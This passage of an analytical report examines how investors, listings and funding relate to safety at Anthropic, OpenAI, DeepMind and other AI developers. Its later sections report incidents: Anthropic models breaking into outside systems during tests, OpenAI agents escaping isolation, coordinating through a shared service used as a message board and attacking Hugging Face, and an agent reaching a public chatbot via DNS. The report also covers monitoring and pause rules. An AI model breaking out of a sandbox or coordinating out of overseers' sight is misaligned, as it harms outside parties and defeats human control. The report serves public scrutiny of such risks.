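The four trustees serving in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a good governance body than an AI safety one. That seems fair, since none of them made a career in AI safety, the first area of expertise Anthropic lists for the trust.

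### Suppliers without votes

Investors can influence a company without voting. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) shows that Anthropic's investors and suppliers overlap closely. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Amazon, which did not take part in the sale, holds 14.6 percent of the company, and Google holds 13.4 percent.

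Suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them powers that their shares do not. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as deliveries and use of its chips reached set milestones, much like the tranches in SoftBank's deal with Cruise. Google offered a further $20 billion, subject to conditions. Each company paid half of its sum at the listing, which removed the conditions on that half. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used its contract to put pressure on Anthropic.

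Financial commitments may put pressure on an AI company even when its investors cannot. Anthropic had promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that some of the payments are due regardless of demand for Anthropic's products, and that missing one obligation could trigger other defaults. A company whose founder cannot be outvoted can still run out of cash, and a long delay to a new model would increase that risk.

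Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale. That would cover its commitments for about 20 months at the first year's rate, without counting revenue or the cash it already had.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic devoted about 69,800 words of its S-1 filing to risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to detect it. The models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic expects that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

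Anthropic conceded that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mills notes that it also disclosed that four of its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, gained administrator access and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe, which is consistent with Trout's estimate that insurers could offer one company about $20 billion in coverage.

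Investors also learned that caution and principle can cost money. Anthropic reported delaying releases for safety reasons, as Gan noted, but its dispute with the American government is a more expensive example. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned that the fight might damage its reputation and drive customers away however the courts rule.

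That dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle. But the dispute is about what customers may do with a model, so it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a model that rivals were about to match.

Unlike the reporters who found the filing alarming, Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. A day earlier, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had described the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate.

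Both readings can be right. Lawyers list every conceivable risk because an omission can lead to a lawsuit, so the length of the list reveals little about what the founders believe or will do. A warning also doesn't commit the company to anything. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, with no estimate of the losses its products could cause everyone else. This is normal for a prospectus, but it means investors are pricing ℓ, the developer's own loss in the earlier illustration, not the total harm.

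Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position on slowing down to be that it will admit outside evaluators on its own, but that any other steps must be taken across the industry. The race model partly supports this position, because a leader that slows down alone may lose its lead to the runner-up. The position is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going, since the whole industry may never agree to slow down. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

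Anthropic acknowledges in the risk section of its filing that safety and commerce can conflict. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a more reassuring line from the filing, that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in Anthropic's culture. If that were always true, the company would have little need for a trust to protect safety from commerce.

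### OpenAI's conditional money

OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a company in 2019 to take investors' money. It capped their profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything more would go to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap was meant for a future in which AI produced enormous wealth, and it was too high to limit investors' profits otherwise.

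The non-profit's board also controlled the company, and investors could not vote on its members. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. But the episode still shows that a board's legal power may be worth little if the company's staff and its main supplier of computing power oppose the board. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

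Investors then used their money to change the rules at OpenAI. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion, reportedly with a right to ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Neither round is known to have included a condition about safety.

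In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business. It dropped that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the plan. In October 2025 it completed a compromise in which the business became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of it. Under the agreement with California, the foundation can appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

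The investors got the end of the cap, which was mainly what they had paid for, and public officials preserved the non-profit's control. The committee's power to halt a release is more explicit than any Frazier could find at Anthropic. But Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision, so the committee has to overrule that decision to stop a release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by keeping the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board.

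Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, whereas the OpenAI foundation's charitable budget rises and falls with the value of OpenAI's shares.

OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published in June, three American companies might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each. Commentators at the time expected OpenAI to try to list before Anthropic. If OpenAI does list, the foundation's right to choose the directors would limit investors' power roughly as the trust and the founders' share do at Anthropic.

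### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no investors of its own. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, now funds it with revenue from advertising and cloud computing. No outside investor can therefore buy a stake in DeepMind alone, attach conditions to its funding or demand that it go public. Alphabet's outside shareholders can't force a change either, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

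The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks in 2021. So the unit has neither impatient investors nor any equivalent of Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation. If Alphabet's executives want to release a model, no independent body at DeepMind has a legal right to refuse.

A rich parent company also passes its own business concerns on to its AI lab. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared to threaten Google's search business, Alphabet merged DeepMind with its other main AI unit and gave the combined team the job of building its most capable models. The funding hazard was about as low as it could be, and the pressure to move faster came from competition.

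### What changes when a company lists

A listed company has to publish far more than a private one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended filing in early November showed Anthropic going from a second-quarter profit of $974 million to a third-quarter loss. The filing also contained new text on AI safety. Outsiders now get figures like these every quarter, though accounting rules do not require a figure for safety spending.

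Shareholders can also sue a company that misleads them, as TuSimple's did when they accused it of misrepresenting its safety. Such lawsuits make false claims expensive. Candour may carry a legal risk too, and Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The safest response for a company's lawyers is often to promise less, because a vague commitment is hard to break. Any damages go to the shareholders, not to people the product has hurt.

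On their second day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell back close to the $83 offer price before closing at $88.91. The company had already raised its money, so the fall cost it nothing directly. The founders' votes prevent a takeover, which lowers what Stein calls π, the weight that managers put on today's share price. π stays above zero because Anthropic may want to sell more shares and its staff already own some.

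Staff can usually sell their shares some months after a company goes public. At a private company, they generally need the company's help to sell, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. A safety researcher who has already sold has less money at stake when deciding whether to object or resign. Either action could give the public a one-time benefit but harm the safety team afterwards.

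The best evidence on departures comes from Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Bernstein studied American companies that had all filed to go public, some of which later withdrew. This avoids simply comparing listed and private companies, which would mislead because companies choose when to list. After filing, a company spends roughly two months marketing its shares, and it is more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index falls in that time. Such a fall has little to do with the quality of the company's research, so it influences which companies withdraw almost at random.

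The companies that went public later produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but other inventors cited their patents roughly 40 percent less. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The public companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying other companies' inventions. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders.

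Applying this to safety research is a fairly big extrapolation. Bernstein measured patents, mostly at companies far smaller than Anthropic, in a period that ended more than 20 years ago. The method also captures companies whose listing depended on two months of market conditions, and Anthropic's probably did not. Still, long-term safety research resembles the kind of work that suffered, and the last result suggests that founders with secure control might protect it if they wanted to.

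### Whether insulation makes a company careful

Rules that limit investors' power protect whatever the people in control want. At Anthropic, their effect depends on what seven founders and up to five trustees want, and whether they will still want it in ten years. Their record before the listing is mixed. They accepted a costly fight with the government, but they also dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, nine months before any public shareholder could have pressed them to.

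Because of their pledges, the founders gain less from each dollar of profit than most founders do. A founder with 240 million shares had about $20 billion at the offer price and would keep about $4 billion. But the causes that receive the rest will get more if the share price rises. The founders also have a non-financial reason to race if they believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Their share protects decisions based on that belief, too, from shareholders who doubt it. No voting rule would fix the problem raised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

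Vehicle companies offer a rough test, though again from another industry, and secure control did not make these owners patient. Ford and Volkswagen, which owned Argo, both had family shareholders who could resist pressure from the stock market. The Ford family has 40 percent of the votes at Ford, and the Porsche and Piëch families have more than half at Volkswagen. Both companies still left Argo after fewer years than General Motors, which has no such family, spent funding Cruise.

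Self-driving companies controlled by their founders seem to have differed in how careful they were about safety. TuSimple's two founders held most of the votes through special shares while, according to former staff, the company was rushing its trucks onto the road. Aurora's founders received shares with ten votes each when it went public, and the company kept much of the safety work it had bought from Uber. Google's founders control Alphabet, the parent company of Waymo, which has the best safety record of the robotaxi developers. These cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show more than that founder control is compatible with both careful and careless conduct.

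Investors don't seem to mind founders keeping control through a separate class of shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders therefore risk little by demanding control, though these figures don't show how they use it.

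### Selling shares or voting them

A shareholder who thinks a company is careless can sell their shares or keep them and vote. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare these options in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), which assumes some investors care at least a little about harm to other people.

A hypothetical precaution would cost a company $1 billion and spare outsiders $3 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000, while everyone else would gain about $2 billion on net. If the shareholder values a stranger's dollar at only one hundred-thousandth of their own, that gain is worth $20,000 to them, so they would vote for the precaution if their vote decided the matter. Very mild concern for others is enough because a deciding vote can affect a huge sum at little personal cost.

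Selling shares works less well than voting. The shares go to buyers who care less about the harm, and the price falls only enough to compensate them for holding more of one company. Managers who care about the company's value will adopt the precaution only if it costs less than the company would lose in value. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voting produces the best result for society if most investors are even slightly concerned about others, while selling does so only if practically all of them are very concerned. If most investors are selfish, selling is the better tool, though it usually achieves too little.

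Shareholder votes can have large effects when each share carries one vote. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, campaigned on climate change and persuaded other shareholders to elect three new directors despite the company's objections. The same campaign would fail at Anthropic even if every other public shareholder joined it. Amazon and Google, the biggest outside holders, could not vote, although they probably know more about Anthropic's models than any pension fund. Investors in OpenAI do not choose its directors, and two people outvote Alphabet's other investors. Shareholders who want more caution at these companies can do little except sell, which is the weaker method in the theory.

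Whether this is a loss depends on how they would have voted. Broccardo and colleagues' argument for shareholder voting holds only if most shareholders care about outsiders, and nobody seems to have polled Anthropic's new shareholders about releasing models more slowly. If most of them would choose speed, as the analysts in Straight Arrow News' prediction might, blocking their votes helps safety for as long as the founders want it. The public's votes would count only if the founders deadlocked over their special share. Outside shareholders would then fill three of the seven board seats, quite possibly during a dispute about whether to slow down.

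## Safety commitments, staff and spending at AI companies as funding grew

Between 2023 and 2026, investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic far more money than any driverless vehicle developer ever received. Both companies, like Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, tightened some safety practices and loosened others, sometimes within weeks of a huge funding round. If developers neglected safety mainly because they were short of cash, OpenAI and Anthropic should have become steadily more careful.

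### Funding and safety changes side by side

The table pairs changes in safety practice with funding events close to them. The dates and sums come from company announcements and press coverage.

| Developer | Funding | Safety change | Does the timing suggest that money caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2023: Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion | July 2023: promises one safety team 20% of its computing power | Possibly, since Microsoft supplied the computing power |
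| Meta | 2023: profits recover after a year of cost-cutting | November 2023: breaks up its Responsible AI team and moves most of the staff to generative AI | No; it looks more like a change of priorities |
| OpenAI | October 2024: raises $6.6 billion | October 2024: closes a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI | Weakly, because the team's head was leaving anyway |
| Google DeepMind | 2025: Alphabet's capital spending rises from about $53 billion to $91 billion | March 2025: releases Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety documentation | No; Alphabet had ample cash before and after |
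| Anthropic | March 2025: raises $3.5 billion | May 2025: switches on stricter safeguards against bioweapons | No; a more capable model triggered them |
| xAI | July 2025: raises $10 billion in debt and shares | July 2025: releases Grok 4 without a safety report, and publishes its frontier safety policy in August, three months late | Only that it could afford the work |
| OpenAI | February 2026: announces a $110 billion round | February 2026: disbands its Mission Alignment team | Weakly, because it disbanded the team first |
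| Anthropic | February 12, 2026: raises $30 billion | February 24, 2026: drops its promise to pause | Only that it was not short of cash |

None of these developers had just lost a backer, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the changes. The changes are just as hard to attribute to the new money, because these companies raise or spend large sums so often that almost any decision will fall close to a funding event.

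### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

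Fortune reported that month that the team never received its promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. The report cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Some of them may have been on the losing side of an internal argument, but Leike said much the same in public. OpenAI has never published how much it gave the team.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it bought later. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI's growth therefore made the pledge easier to keep, but Fortune reported that the company still did not keep it. This fits the earlier suggestion that a rich developer may run short of computing power for safety long before it runs short of money.

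OpenAI's closures of two teams, in October 2024 and February 2026, are weaker evidence because both teams were small and their staff moved to other jobs in the company. OpenAI described the second closure as routine reorganisation, which it may have been. Without knowing what the staff did next, outsiders can't tell whether the work stopped.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

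In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety measures failed to keep up with its models, Firstpost reports. In place of the old requirements, Anthropic (2026) described a roadmap of "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", which it said were not hard commitments. It also separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

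Anthropic kept one promise to slow down, in a narrower form. TIME reported that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors. The requirement to be ahead has some logic, because in the race model only the leader can slow down without losing its place. But observers described Anthropic and OpenAI as level by November 2026, and a company in a close race may seldom consider itself far enough ahead to stop.

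Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

1. The capability levels proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
2. The political climate had turned against regulation, so reaching a dangerous level was unlikely to prompt governments to act.
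3. One company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that considered the strongest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible".

The company gave the press a blunter explanation. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

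Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some thought that safety commitments from any AI company were now worthless, and many expected Anthropic to keep working on safety only where this did not interfere much with business. The company's own assessment partly supports these critics. Anthropic said that the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests, and that it had met the requirements so far at reasonable cost. It gave up a rule that had worked, because it doubted that the rule would keep working at higher levels.

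But the old policy was less firm in practice than the critics might suppose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. For about nine of those eleven months, Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force. The public learned of the lapse through a risk report, which version 3.0 requires every three to six months.

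### Why a rich company loosened its promise

Starsky lost its safety engineers when its money ran out, and Argo lost its outside advisers when its owners stopped paying. Anthropic was not short of money when it changed its policy, having raised $30 billion twelve days earlier. Mowshowitz calculates from its October 2026 filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but those figures are weaker evidence because they date from eight months after the change. The studies of companies that were short of cash therefore do not explain Anthropic's decision.

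Competition is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic cited it, and the remaining promise to delay depends on the position of rivals. Ambiguous tests alone would not explain that condition, because a test is equally ambiguous whoever is ahead. In the earlier illustration, this pressure is c, the rate at which rivals take the market, not h, the funding hazard. Patient backers can lower h at their own company, but by funding several developers at once they may raise c for all of them.

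Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which make a long pause risky, are a plausible but weaker explanation. The company appears to have signed most of the largest deals after February. It may have already expected to sign them by then, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the policy.

Political pressure is harder to assess. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the defence secretary met Dario Amodei to demand that the company end its limits on military use. Anthropic refused two days later, with serious consequences for the company. A company simply giving in to Washington would not have refused. The political reason Anthropic gave was the lack of regulation, which leaves a cautious company exposed to less cautious ones, so this reason is mostly about competition.

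Anthropic may also have sincerely changed its mind about what works. The problem with the biological tests was real, and a threshold that nobody can detect is a bad trigger for a pause. But Anthropic could have set a cruder, stricter trigger, and it chose a weaker one. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. If Anthropic's beliefs and incentives both favored these changes, it is hard to tell which drove them.

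### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic no longer promises to pause, so it matters more whether outsiders can check its account of its own risks. METR has reviewed parts of that account several times.

The first published result was METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

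In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

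If a model is safe mostly because it is not very capable, this reassurance will weaken as stronger models reduce the safety margin.

The terms of the October review were poor, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic then announced better terms on October 15, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

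In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

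Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to the arrangement itself, because preparing for METR has already uncovered a problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins that it later disclosed to investors. It found the fourth only while gathering transcripts to give to METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

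### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is a test of whether a serious incident makes backers less patient, as the Cruise crash apparently did. The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they wrote files to an internal service that stored software components, used it as a message board, and reached the internet through it. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack.

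| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff start investigating after the shared service fails |
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers the attack on Hugging Face and stops it |
| Late July | It begins a two-week pause in some training |
| August 7 | It decides that its next model, Astra, may have critical hacking ability |
| August 18 | It announces new safeguards and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
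| September 20 | An agent reaches the internet again, and OpenAI pauses a second time |
| September 28 | It publishes guidelines for safety cases |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on AI agent attacks |
| October 1 | The second pause ends |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI over the July attack |
| November 18 | OpenAI describes its new system of safeguards and reviews |

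#### The first pause

In the first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work caused "great cost and delays". When computing environments met the new standard, the company moved safety and alignment work into them first.

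Besides the break-in, OpenAI also cited Astra as a cause. Since April 2025, OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, had required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. So OpenAI might have slowed some of this work even without the break-in. The immediate shutdown of risky research jobs in July is easier to attribute to the incident.

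Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in stopping, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that had forced OpenAI to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own four incidents make this argument less convincing, though they were different in kind. A configuration error had left its models connected to the internet while they were told they were in a simulation, whereas OpenAI's agents had found a way around the barriers.

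#### The second pause

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had also set a rule in August that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the work.

On September 20 an agent discovered that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, which seems to have been much longer than the August rule allowed.

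Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, judged the August measures insufficient. Kahn adds that OpenAI had by then admitted to dozens of other unauthorised actions by its agents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. But all of these actions took place before July 20. OpenAI disclosed the September escape within five days.

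This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. In the earlier illustration, with ρ at 0.5, a delay of that length lowers the value of a launch by about 3 percent. That loss is small compared with the loss at Cruise, which was out of driverless service for over a year before General Motors gave up on it. The estimate excludes engineering costs and the longer hold on the largest run.

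#### Reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system with three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it cannot yet depend on alignment alone, so during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

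The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so a faster switch would have saved little time if the delay in September came from people deciding what to do. OpenAI has also arranged for monitors to stop a job automatically when a model reaches the internet, which looks like the more useful change.

Safety cases are less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". An internal advisory group may examine decisions at each stage and the board's safety committee oversees them, but this process gives no outsider the power to reject a safety case.

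### Who forced the changes at OpenAI

No major investor has publicly withdrawn from OpenAI over the break-in or made new funding conditional on better security. Backers may have complained in private, but OpenAI does not mention any complaints. Customers do not seem to have forced the changes either. Many kept using its models, and a company spokesperson said customers would not pay directly for the extra monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's investors are therefore presumably paying for it.

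Regulators played a limited part. OpenAI had already published a governance framework in May, which it said showed how it met new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). These laws changed the company's paperwork but did not prevent the break-in. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the U.S. Senate about AI agent incidents after both pauses had begun (Painter, 2026). No agency appears to have ordered either pause.

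California filed its lawsuit two days before OpenAI described its new system, but after OpenAI had introduced the main parts in August and September. Fear of such a lawsuit could still have influenced the company from the start, because a firm whose software has just attacked another firm will certainly have consulted its lawyers.

OpenAI stopped mostly by its own choice and decided for itself when to start again. Cruise made neither decision itself. Its executives refused to ground the fleet, and the state grounded it instead. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping, but it was also free to continue, and a company under more pressure might have done so.

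On this evidence, a serious incident does not necessarily shorten investors' patience. Nobody was physically hurt, OpenAI had no permit to lose, and it was still earning money from models already released. Cruise had almost no other revenue once its cars stopped. Anthropic's investors were just as calm, buying $81 billion of its shares less than three months after it disclosed its fourth incident. AI investors would probably react as General Motors did only if an accident stopped sales.

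### Figures for safety spending

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the model activity being monitored. If that activity made up 30 percent of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 6 percent to the total. OpenAI has not said what its real proportion is. Its estimate is unrelated to the 20 percent of a fixed stock of computing power that the company promised the Superalignment team, and is not comparable with the 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic estimated for safety work in one week of July.

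Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure. Percentages for AI companies' safety budgets circulate online, often without a source or any indication of what they are a percentage of. They are unusable, even as rough guides, because safety's shares of research staff, computing and total spending could differ severalfold at the same company.

Time for outside testing is an easier form of safety investment to observe, and it seems to have shrunk. Some testers told Axios in July that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared one connection with usage limits, while the tests needed ever more computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. These complaints come from a few people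 who would benefit from more access, but they describe much the same limits on testing that Bova and colleagues assumed in their simulation, at companies that could easily have paid for more testing.

### Safety grades and the statement against Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to rank the companies. In the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Axios' headline on the 2026 edition described a retreat from safety pledges.

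The grades bear little relation to wealth, since Meta has one of the richest owners and one of the lowest grades. A higher grade does not necessarily mean a safer company, because a developer can improve its grade just by answering the questionnaire or writing a better policy. The institute also cannot check how much computing power or authority the safety staff have, and it changes its indicators between editions.

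The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, has publicly criticized Anthropic, one of the companies it grades. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, he and other scientists, lawyers and technology executives signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement. The signatories also included the economist Oliver Hart, whose theory of selling and voting shares appeared earlier, and Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face.

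*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI while selling investors on its plans to build it, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's own documents largely support the first two, though it would dispute the word "weakened". The third is more debatable, because Anthropic sought changes to a Californian safety bill in 2024 but endorsed the law that the state passed the following year.

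The coalition's breadth makes it look more persuasive than it is. Some signatories want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster, so they can hardly share one idea of what a safe company would do. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has also advised xAI, a competitor with lower safety grades. The statement singles out Anthropic for trading on a reputation for safety without claiming that its rivals are more careful, though a company could have the highest safety grade in its industry and still be unsafe.

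Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement publicly in any detail. The listing went ahead the next day and was the largest ever. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. Buyers may have disagreed with the charges, or they may have agreed and bought anyway, since a company racing to build self-improving AI could be both dangerous and a very profitable investment.
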